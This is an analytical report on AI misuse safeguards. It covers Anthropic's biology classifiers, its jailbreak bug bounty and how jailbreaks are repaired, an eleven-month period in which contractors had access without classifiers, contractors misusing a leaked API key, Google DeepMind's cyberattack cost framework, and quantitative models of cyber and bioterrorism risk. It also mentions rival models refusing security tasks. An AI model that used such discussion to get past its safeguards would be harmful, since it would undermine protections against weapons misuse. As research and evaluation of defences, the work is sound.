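They also burden honest users, and how much depends on how precisely Anthropic can separate dangerous biology from the rest. The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 was broad at launch because a narrower one that could also withstand jailbreaks needed more research. Anthropic estimates that waiting for it would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more benign uses, with advice from internal and external experts.

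Some customers need answers that the classifiers would block. As of February, Anthropic had allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions and had exempted a few hundred other people after vetting them by hand. It also offers a version without these classifiers to people with US Secret or Top Secret clearance, who can use it only on isolated government networks. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted individual employees of large organisations who can show a need, instead of the whole organisation, which leaves fewer exempt accounts for an attacker to steal.

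Threat intelligence covers some of what vetting misses. Contractors search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks on sale and for leaked API keys, especially those from organisations with exemptions. When anyone finds a working jailbreak, Anthropic bases its response on how widely known, broad and effective the jailbreak is, what a repair would cost, and how much the repair would disrupt legitimate users.

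### Offline monitoring

A plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, had four layers of safeguards. One of them, slower monitoring of the model's answers after users had received them, later lost its place as a layer. Because nobody is waiting for the result, this monitoring can use stronger models than a real-time classifier can. In May 2025, Anthropic still described it as a possible way to spot jailbreaks in use and measure how often people discover them.

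By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" monitoring past traffic, explaining only that it had not found this "actionable enough to prioritize". The decision removed a source of evidence, though it might be a sensible use of staff time if most alerts turned out to be false or concerned things the classifiers had already stopped. Anthropic reported that it knew of no public universal jailbreak against its classifiers since May 2025, and that its investigators had found none in private spaces either. It conceded that it couldn't tell whether there were none or its investigators had failed to get into the right places. Monitoring past traffic might have helped settle this, since it can catch an attacker who never mentions a jailbreak to anyone.

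Anthropic seems to have returned to a version of the idea. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company reviewed 30 days of activity and identified about 35 distinct research efforts that might be concerning. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company is also moving towards keeping 30 days of data from its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. This fits the threat model well. If a novice needs dozens of answers over several weeks, the pattern of questions may be easier to recognise than any single question.

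### Goals that a red team can meet or miss

Red teams need a more specific goal than "find a jailbreak", because almost any odd answer could count as one. Anthropic's bug bounty gives approved hackers eight harmful biological questions that the classifiers would block. Hackers succeed if they get informative answers, which an automated system grades. The company pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and smaller amounts for narrower ones, so hackers also have a reason to report partial successes. On average, more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025.

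These terms follow closely from the threat model, since they reward both breadth and quality. But eight questions are a small sample. If they were a random selection from everything a novice might ask, a trick that worked on all eight could still fail on up to 31% of the rest, at 95% confidence. The bounty also doesn't test whether an attacker could continue for weeks without Anthropic noticing, because the hackers use accounts that the company has set aside for attacks. Anthropic also watches for signs that other buyers will pay more for universal jailbreaks, which would give hackers a reason to stop reporting them.

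A company can also measure how long it takes to repair jailbreaks. In its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The February report suggests that the company did better than this, since it knew of none. But jailbreaks reported privately, through the bounty and by outside red teams, took longer to repair than Anthropic had hoped, and it was still working on the latest one. The company did not publish its target or the actual repair times.

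The prediction also leaves out how long each jailbreak lasts, which is important to the threat model. One day in ten is about 36 days a year, which could be twelve jailbreaks that each last three days or a single one that lasts five weeks. A novice whose cell cultures keep failing would have to wait for the next jailbreak in the first case, but could get help nearly every day for more than a month in the second. A limit on how long any one jailbreak keeps working would therefore be a better goal than a limit on the total number of days.

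Anthropic has the more ambitious goal of making its internal red teams better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounties combined. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists this among the company's plans for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic describes such plans as public goals that it will grade openly, rather than firm commitments. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to meeting all the goals for these models, and that meeting them would not be enough.

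Anthropic could test this goal by giving its internal team and the bounty hackers the same classifier and the same number of weeks, then comparing the broad, high-quality jailbreaks they found. An advantage of this comparison is that the standard rises as the outside hackers improve. But it also falls if the best hackers lose interest, and Anthropic controls how much it pays them. Even if the internal team clearly won, a determined attacker might still find a jailbreak that both groups had missed.

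In its principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, instead asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve before anyone tests them. To use invented numbers, a requirement for Anthropic's novice might be that a skilled red team with three months and $100,000 should find no jailbreak that works on more than half of a hidden set of questions, and that the company should repair any public jailbreak within three days. With real numbers, a red team could report a pass or a fail. Without a requirement set in advance, a developer can look at the results and then decide that they were good enough.

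Anthropic describes the attacker, names the failure it fears most and defines success for its bounty hunters. It has also committed to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as the first version, though the value of that commitment depends on how good the first version was. But the February report doesn't give a level of red-team success at which the company would judge its safeguards inadequate. The prediction of one day in five to ten comes closest, but Anthropic said only that it would "consider costly remediations as needed" if that figure were exceeded by a wide margin.

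Two outside testers, the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, attacked the classifiers before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that they found a range of weaknesses, which the company used to improve its defences.

### Eleven months without classifiers

All this work went into defending classifiers that did not cover a large group of people, the contractors Anthropic pays to talk to its models and rate the answers. They do this on what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms. The blocking classifiers did not run on any of that traffic from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its second risk report, published on 14 August 2026.

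The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) cites the report's figures of about 50,000 people with this access and around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", the novices in its threat model for known weapons. The company thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

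A setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use had caused the problem. It turned off both the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing suspicious reached a reviewer.

Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could serve both good and bad ends, but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

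That conclusion is probably right, but staff didn't read most of the red-teaming transcripts, which weakens the review. According to The Next Web, a red-teaming role was the job Anthropic thought a threat actor could have used. If five of the 378 transcripts had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. Even a reader who saw one might not have recognised it, since a red teamer's job is to ask for dangerous things.

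The Next Web reports that part of Anthropic's reassurance was that most conversations were short. As ai.rud.is explains, this reassurance depends on the assumption about sustained help, which Anthropic was unsure of in February. A contractor could also get repeated help by starting a new short conversation every day. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each over the eleven months, while the threat model assumes that a novice needs only dozens. Almost all of these were presumably ordinary work, but the access lasted long enough for the kind of project Anthropic fears.

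The same platforms had a second, smaller failure. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had used a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to them for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers for biology. The company cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get model weights or customer data.

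Because of the larger gap, Anthropic now says that its models' risk in February, which it had then rated "very low" for known weapons, was low. It also thinks that other undiscovered problems of the same kind are more likely than it had believed. Mowshowitz likewise takes the correction as a sign that there may be more errors.

### Whether the threat model had covered contractors

According to The Next Web, the August report acknowledges that in February, Anthropic "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

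The closest route in the February report was the abuse of a trusted customer's exemption. Anthropic called this unlikely because it vetted and monitored trusted customers and set security requirements for them. The contractors had much the same access with far weaker checks, and there were about five times as many of them as the commercial exemptions allowed for.

In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic also wrote that it would consider a failure of the classifiers that check answers somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak was available, only worse, and that it expected such failures to be rare. By then the contractors had been without blocking classifiers for about nine months. Anthropic had anticipated this kind of failure but had not checked everywhere it could occur. It was already sending identical test questions to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its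 own platform to make sure that the classifiers blocked the same things on each. The same test on the contractors' platforms would probably have found the gap in a day.

The wording of Anthropic's safety policy may have contributed. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous through its "product surfaces" or through stolen weights, but a contractor rating answers uses neither. The July 2026 version, released after Anthropic had closed the gap, has the same wording. It explicitly mentions contractors only in the much stricter recommendations for models that can automate research.

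The bug bounty also could not have caught this failure, however good the hackers were, because they attack a version of the model with its classifiers switched on. To find it, a red team would have needed a broader goal, such as getting one of the eight forbidden answers from any account that a person with an undergraduate science degree could obtain. That goal starts from the attacker in the threat model, who would use either a jailbreak or a job application to get in.

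In August, Anthropic did consider at least one more unusual route, in which an outsider hijacks an AI agent that has broad internet access and an exemption from the classifiers, and uses it to work on a weapon. According to ai.rud.is, the company thinks this route is extremely unlikely to provide meaningful help, partly because of incentives. Anyone who could reliably hijack such agents could already use them to get free computing for ordinary work, which would be easier and would make money at a much larger scale. No large operation of that kind has come to light, so the practical obstacles are probably considerable. The argument is weaker for an attacker who needs only one agent for a few weeks and doesn't want to make money from it.

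## Google DeepMind's method of finding the costly steps in a cyberattack

Biological attacks are so rare that Anthropic had to work out their bottlenecks mostly from expert opinion and trials with volunteers. Cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts can study real ones and estimate the resources each step took. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) use such estimates in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* to decide which abilities Google DeepMind should test for.

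Google DeepMind wanted results that defenders could act on. If a model does well on a reverse-engineering puzzle, a hospital's security team learns that the model is skilled, but not whether to change anything. An estimate of which parts of an attack the model makes cheaper would be more useful to the team.

### From 12,000 cases to 50 challenges

The researchers began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and a large collection of other incidents. From these they put together a "basket" of typical attacks. The idea comes from economics, where statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Here the price is what an attacker must spend to carry out the same attacks as AI improves.

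The basket contains seven attack chains: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two ways of exploiting badly built websites, and zero-day attacks. The researchers prioritized chains with high expected harm. They judged likelihood by how known hacking groups in more than 20 countries, most of them state-backed, had used AI.

Next, the researchers looked for the steps that cost attackers most. Ten of Google's offensive security experts studied 13 of the most damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. For each phase of the kill chain, they estimated the days of work and the direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers valued this labour at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10%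 of the attack's total cost.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the victim | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious tool | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the victim | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run it | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
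| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Directs it from outside | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

Together, preparing the tool and studying the victim accounted for more than half of the average attack's cost. At the salary the researchers used, $206,700 pays for about five months of one expert's time.

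The ranking of those two phases is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The $525,000 average in the last row comes mostly from one case, the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020, and falls to $16,500 without it. For six of the 13 attacks, only one expert made an estimate, and a second commented on it. The 10% rule is also lenient, because if all seven phases cost the same, each would make up 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. The researchers chose attacks that had worked or nearly worked, so the estimates leave out what attackers spend on failures.

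To test the bottleneck skills, the researchers used 50 challenges from the security company Pattern Labs' unpublished library, so that models could not have seen the solutions in training. They then mapped the results onto the phases of an attack to see where a model might lower the cost.

### Why cost matters to an attacker

If an attacker weighs gain against cost, making one step cheaper matters only if it lowers the total cost enough to affect whether they attack. AI can save no more on a step than the step originally cost.

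In an invented example, an attacker has a 50% chance of making $100,000 from a company, for an expected gain of $50,000. The example ignores the risk of arrest to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Step | Without AI | AI makes getting in 90% cheaper | AI makes preparation 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and study the victim | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Prepare the tools | $60,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
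| Get in | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Stay hidden | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Turn access into money | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $95,500 | $46,000 |

Without AI, the attack loses money. A model that is very good at breaking in would score well on a test of that skill, but the attack would still cost nearly twice what it brings in. A model equally good at preparation would make the attack profitable. Turning access into money would then be the bottleneck, at 43% of the total cost, so evaluators should test for that step next.

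Evaluators can use the same table to set a goal for a red team. The other four steps cost $40,000, so the attack is no longer profitable if safeguards keep the cost of preparation above $10,000. A red team can try to complete the preparation for less than $10,000, including the cost of its own hours, and report whether it succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly propose judging defences by the costs they impose on an attacker who uses AI. They also want red teams that imitate particular hacking groups to consider which steps AI has made cheaper for those groups.

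A step's cost in money doesn't fully capture its difficulty or risk, though. A step that takes a Google expert two days might take a novice a year, or the novice might never manage it. The survey's ranking therefore suits professional criminals and spies better than beginners, who could get stuck at a phase that looks cheap in the table. The survey also leaves out the risk of getting caught.

### How Google's models have scored

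The first model tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. (The paper's introduction says it solved 12, with a slightly different split.) It often made small errors in commands, or kept trying minor variations on an idea that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that the AI of the time mostly let them work faster and on a larger scale.

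The model's success rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection and only about 6% on those about exploiting flaws. Skill at avoiding detection helps mainly with installation and with command and control, which together made up less than 10% of the average attack's cost. By the method's logic, defenders should worry relatively little about this strength, yet the paper singles out evasion as a threat that other evaluations underestimate. The paper may still be right, because an attacker who hides better is less likely to be arrested and can keep stealing for longer, and the survey did not put a price on either benefit.

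Eight months later, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The rise since Gemini 2.0 Flash is partly due to different test conditions. Google now counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded, and it let the model search the web.

Whether one success in 200 attempts is useful to an attacker depends on the step. An attacker preparing a tool on their own computer can fail 199 times without anyone noticing, but a few failures inside a victim's network might set off an alarm.

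The result put Gemini 3 Pro above Google's alert threshold, which flags a model that may reach the company's "critical capability level" before the next full assessment. Google had expected the old challenges to become too easy and had prepared 13 harder ones, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. The model card for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports the same conclusion, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas. For Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, Google could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds across its risk areas, according to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

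Google's experts look at the test results and judge whether the model has reached the critical level. The cost estimates help them choose and interpret the tests, but Google doesn't use a formula to convert the number of challenges solved into an amount of money saved.

### Two shared thresholds and three open questions

Other developers have identified similar dangers using different methods. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report of February 2026 compared its members' policies and found that they use versions of the same two thresholds. A model reaches the first when it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second when it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign.

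Both thresholds describe a fall in the cost of an attack. Help for non-experts reduces the skill they need, while full automation removes most of the labour, so the number of attacks depends on how much computing an attacker can pay for rather than how many hackers they can recruit.

The policies differ considerably in detail. Amazon describes an attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated takeover of a company network that follows best practice, although the Forum finds little agreement on what best practice is. Google does not specify an attacker. Its threshold is enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This fits a method based on cost but is hard for outsiders to check.

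It is still an open question what counts as "significant" help. Under the cost method, help is significant if it makes many attacks worthwhile that weren't before. In the example above, the 54% cut in total cost makes the attack profitable, but a 45% cut would leave it slightly unprofitable. If the victim were worth $120,000 to the attacker, a 45% cut would be enough. An analyst therefore can't use a single percentage as the threshold without knowing roughly how many victims there are at each value.

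It is also unsettled whether many small attacks should count as one catastrophe. If AI leads to 20,000 extra break-ins at small firms and each does $50,000 of damage, a calculation of expected harm treats them the same as a single $1 billion attack. But small attacks give warning, so banks and software makers can adapt after the first few hundred. On the other hand, the specialists who help victims recover can handle only so many cases at once, and the Forum raises the possibility that a large population of novice attackers could upset the balance between attack and defence. Developers should probably count the small attacks, because a company that tests only for large ones could miss the more likely way for damage to reach that total.

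The third gap is that company policies, as the Forum notes, generally contain little about highly skilled attackers, such as state agencies. Microsoft's is a partial exception, since its highest level includes helping a well-resourced expert to attack hardened targets. The Forum suggests that such attackers may gain less from AI in the short term and pay more attention to international norms, but it accepts that they could do the most harm.

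For states, it would make more sense to measure how many hours of scarce experts' time an attack takes than its cost in dollars. An agency with a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars won't decide to attack a power grid because the operation has become $200,000 cheaper. But it may have only 50 people who can do the hardest work, and if AI lets each of them run four operations at once, the agency can attack far more targets.

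For now, the Forum recommends testing whether a model does much better than other available resources at five tasks: planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. It advises companies to weigh the results together, since no single test is likely to be enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

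### The balance between attack and defence

Most of these abilities also help defenders. An AI model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner, who can then fix it. A threat model that counts only the attacker's savings will therefore overstate the danger, perhaps by a lot. In the earlier example, cheap preparation cut the attack's cost to $46,000. If the company's own use of AI also cuts the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 25%, the expected gain falls to $25,000. That is less than the attack costs, so the attacker is better off leaving the company alone.

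How well this works depends partly on whether defenders find the same flaws as attackers. Some evidence comes from July 2026, when Google DeepMind (2026) had three models search V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version specialised for security, found 55 confirmed flaws. The ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. These two weaker models both missed the same 10 of the 55. A defender who ran both could thus have fixed up to 45 of the flaws that an attacker with the best model would find, leaving the attacker at least 10. Defenders therefore need access to models about as good as the attackers' models, preferably before the attackers have them.

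Safeguards can interfere with such testing. Google DeepMind left newer models from Anthropic and other rivals out of a related comparison because the models refused to do the tasks.

AI progress may not help attackers and defenders equally. In Google DeepMind's published scores, Gemini 4 Carbon beat the earlier Gemini 4 Argon by 3 points on CWE-bench, a test of fixing flaws, and by nearly 13 points on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting them. Points on the two tests aren't equivalent, so this is only weak evidence that models are improving faster at attack than at defense.

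Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) already includes an estimate of the balance. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but it recommends only RAND's security level 2 with some additions, partly aimed at insiders and well-resourced criminals. It reasons that, because of automated defence and "social adaptation" after a theft, the benefits of stricter security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. This holds only if defenders can adapt before the thieves do serious damage.

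### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic took a different approach in April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that Anthropic would not release the model to the public. Instead, the company gave access to large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

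Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of the zero-days without human guidance.

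Under Google's method, this result is much more worrying than Gemini 2.0 Flash's skill at avoiding detection. Finding unknown flaws and building tools to exploit them can take experts months, and this work falls largely within the phase that cost attackers most in the survey. The software developer Simon Willison agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

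The argument for giving defenders a head start is that they need more time. An attacker can use a flaw on the day they find it, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, tell the software's maintainers, wait for a fix, and get millions of users to install it.

By June, the head start had let the first 50 or so partners find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But the defenders' bottleneck had also moved, and Anthropic now placed it in verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. When the company published its technical account in April, maintainers had fully patched less than 1% of the flaws the model had found, according to the website Mostly Serious. That figure was bound to be low so early. Still, if a team of volunteers can fix 20 flaws a month, a list of 500 makes its software little safer in the short run,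 and a leak of that list would make it considerably less safe.

The share of flaws that users had patched by the time attackers could get a similar model would therefore be a better measure of the project's success than the number of flaws found. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such a model within 6 to 12 months. The gap may have been shorter, since by August OpenAI could not rule out that its next model was at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity.

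Access was also narrow. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. Those outside the project had to rely on partners to repair the software they used. This arrangement is less unfair because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, and Anthropic chose partners with that in mind. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

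On balance, the restriction seems justified, because Anthropic could widen access later but could not take back knowledge of thousands of unpatched flaws once attackers had it. The slow pace of patching also casts doubt on Google's case for lighter security. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview's weights in April, they would have had immediate access to most of those flaws, and automated defence would have needed months to catch up.

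Both companies have since moved towards giving different users different versions of a model. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable, which declines risky security requests or passes them to another model, while vetted defenders and researchers get Mythos. In October, Anthropic expanded its verification scheme for security professionals to three tiers of access.

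Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google gave the model to trusted defenders before other customers, in a version without cyber safeguards. Google says Argon can confirm and repair flaws as well as find them, which would help with the step that now holds defenders back. The model also found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, but Google did not say whether anyone had fixed it.

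With this arrangement, the balance depends on how well a company checks its users. Posing as a defender or stealing a defender's login may cost a criminal much less than building a comparable model. The contractors with the misused API key were using Mythos Preview the same month Anthropic announced that it was too dangerous for general release.

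## Numerical models of AI-aided cyberattack and bioterrorism

Google DeepMind's cost estimates show which steps of a cyberattack are expensive, but not how much extra harm would follow if AI made them cheap. To estimate that, an analyst also needs to know how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much damage they do. The usual formula multiplies four inputs:

$$\text{harm per year} = N \times f \times p \times D$$

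$N$ is the number of attackers, $f$ is how many attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the average damage from a success.

Suppose, in an invented example, that criminal gangs lock the computers of small town councils and demand money to unlock them.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Plausible range with AI | Annual harm across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
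| Gangs | 200 | 300 | 250 to 400 | $200 million to $320 million |
| Attempts per gang per year | 10 | 20 | 10 to 60 | $120 million to $720 million |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 6% to 10% | $180 million to $300 million |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 to $1 million | $144 million to $480 million |
| Harm per year | $40 million | $240 million | | |

Without AI, the gangs make 2,000 attempts a year and succeed in 100 of them, causing $40 million in damage. With AI, they make 6,000 attempts and succeed in 480, causing $240 million in damage. AI therefore adds $200 million a year. None of the inputs more than doubles, but the total rises sixfold because the changes multiply. If AI changed only one of the four inputs, the total would be $60 million, $80 million, $64 million or $50 million, depending on the input. The increases over the original $40 million in those four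 cases add up to $94 million, less than half of what AI adds when it changes all four inputs together.

The last column shows which assumption affects the result most. Each row varies one input across its range and keeps the others at their values with AI. Because the inputs are multiplied together, a 10% error in any of them causes a 10% error in the total. The most uncertain input therefore matters most, and in this example that is the number of attempts. An analyst with time for more research should study how often gangs attack rather than refine the success rate.

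### SaferAI's nine cyber models

In December 2025 a team led by the non-profit SaferAI published nine risk models built on this formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and uses RAND's five classes to describe the attackers. The team favoured attacks that are already common and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the nine are not a representative sample of all cyberattacks.

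The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances of success at each step. Murray and colleagues take the 14 tactics that MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue listed at the time, keep those whose failure would end the attack, and estimate the attacker's chance of success at each, given success at the one before. An attack with four such steps at 50% each succeeds about 6% of the time. Raising every step to 60% doubles that to 13%, so modest help throughout an attack can matter as much as a breakthrough at one step.

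To link these chances to what AI can do, the team uses two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks five from each benchmark. It then asks experts conditional questions, such as how likely a gang is to get into a small company's network if it uses an AI model that can solve a given task and all the easier ones. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.

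Making these estimates takes a lot of expert time. Nine security experts made them for one of the nine risk models, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The team estimates the uncertainty in the total with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. Each time, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each input from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the result is. All the values in each repetition come from the same expert because someone who is pessimistic about one input may be pessimistic about the others too.

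The results compare attackers with no useful AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with an AI that can solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. With the AI of October 2025, expected losses were higher than without AI in seven of the nine risk models, and the largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. Expected losses were higher still with the stronger AI. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. No single input explained most of the increase across the nine models. The number of attempts, which mattered most in the town council example, was never the largest contributor.

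Expected losses fell in the other two risk models, espionage by top states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrow, symmetrical ranges where the estimates without AI had a long tail of large losses. Cutting off that tail lowers the average, so the drop is probably not evidence that AI makes spies less effective. Murray and colleagues think both the experts' reasoning and their narrower ranges contributed.

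The simulated experts also differed from the human experts in the one risk model that both groups worked on. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Overall, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. If the humans were right, the risk estimates in the other eight models are probably too low. But the human estimates were not fully reliable either. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the value without it.

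The link to benchmarks is another weakness. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI model can deceive people, so the finding that AI helps most with phishing rests on the judgement that a model good at hacking puzzles can also write convincing emails. The risk models also assume that attackers get full use of the AI without safeguards, and that defenders do not adapt. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The October 2025 results are also out of date. Given what Claude Mythos Preview found in April 2026, the third situation is probably closer to the present than the second.

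### From a laboratory result to expected deaths

Bioterrorism is harder to model because nobody has yet carried out a successful attack of the kind that worries people most. Righetti (2025) attempts it in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit. This work is not fully independent of SaferAI's, since SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), thanks Righetti for advice or review.

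Righetti considers one narrow threat, in which one to five people without backing from a state or terrorist organisation make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He asks how much the risk would rise if future AI passed two tests. In the first test, a laboratory trial would have to show that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. A laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no increase close to that size, even on easier tasks. In the second test, judges from the US national security community would have to rate attack plans written with AI at least 7 out of 9 on average.

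The estimate has six inputs, some of which differ between three groups of people. Arrows mark the values that change if AI passes both tests.

| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
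| Share of those who would also succeed in the real world | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

(The published tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the formula treats it as the share who succeed, and the results only come out right that way.)

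By this estimate, the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year today, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI passes both tests and nobody adds safeguards, the chance rises to about 1%, with a range of 0.15% to nearly 13%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Using a US government value of about $8.75 million per life, Righetti estimates the additional harm at about $100 billion a year. If AI could also help people find more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would be about 52,000 a year.

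When the central values are multiplied, PhDs account for about three quarters of the present risk, although they are by far the smallest group. If AI passes the tests, science and engineering graduates account for about 60%. But Righetti assumes that people without PhDs would be twice as likely to try once they knew that AI had improved their chances. Without that assumption, the annual chance would rise only to about 0.7%, so nearly half of the increase depends on a guess about motive that no laboratory trial can check.

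Righetti also varies the inputs for science and engineering graduates, separately and together. If their laboratory success rate rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If the share who would attempt an attack rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A developer that measures only how much its model helps in a laboratory could miss most of the danger if the model also makes people more willing to attempt an attack.

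The risk also depends on how long attackers persist. Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots and a survey that, of attackers who work for a month, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. He checked this against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. An AI that helps only people willing to work for a year would therefore add fairly little risk, because most attackers would have given up by then or moved on to explosives.

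The figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians of the simulated results. Expected harm is an average, and averages are much higher than medians when a few outcomes are enormous. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for products of uncertain numbers, the 90% ranges imply averages of about 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. The additional harm would then be about four times the difference between the medians.

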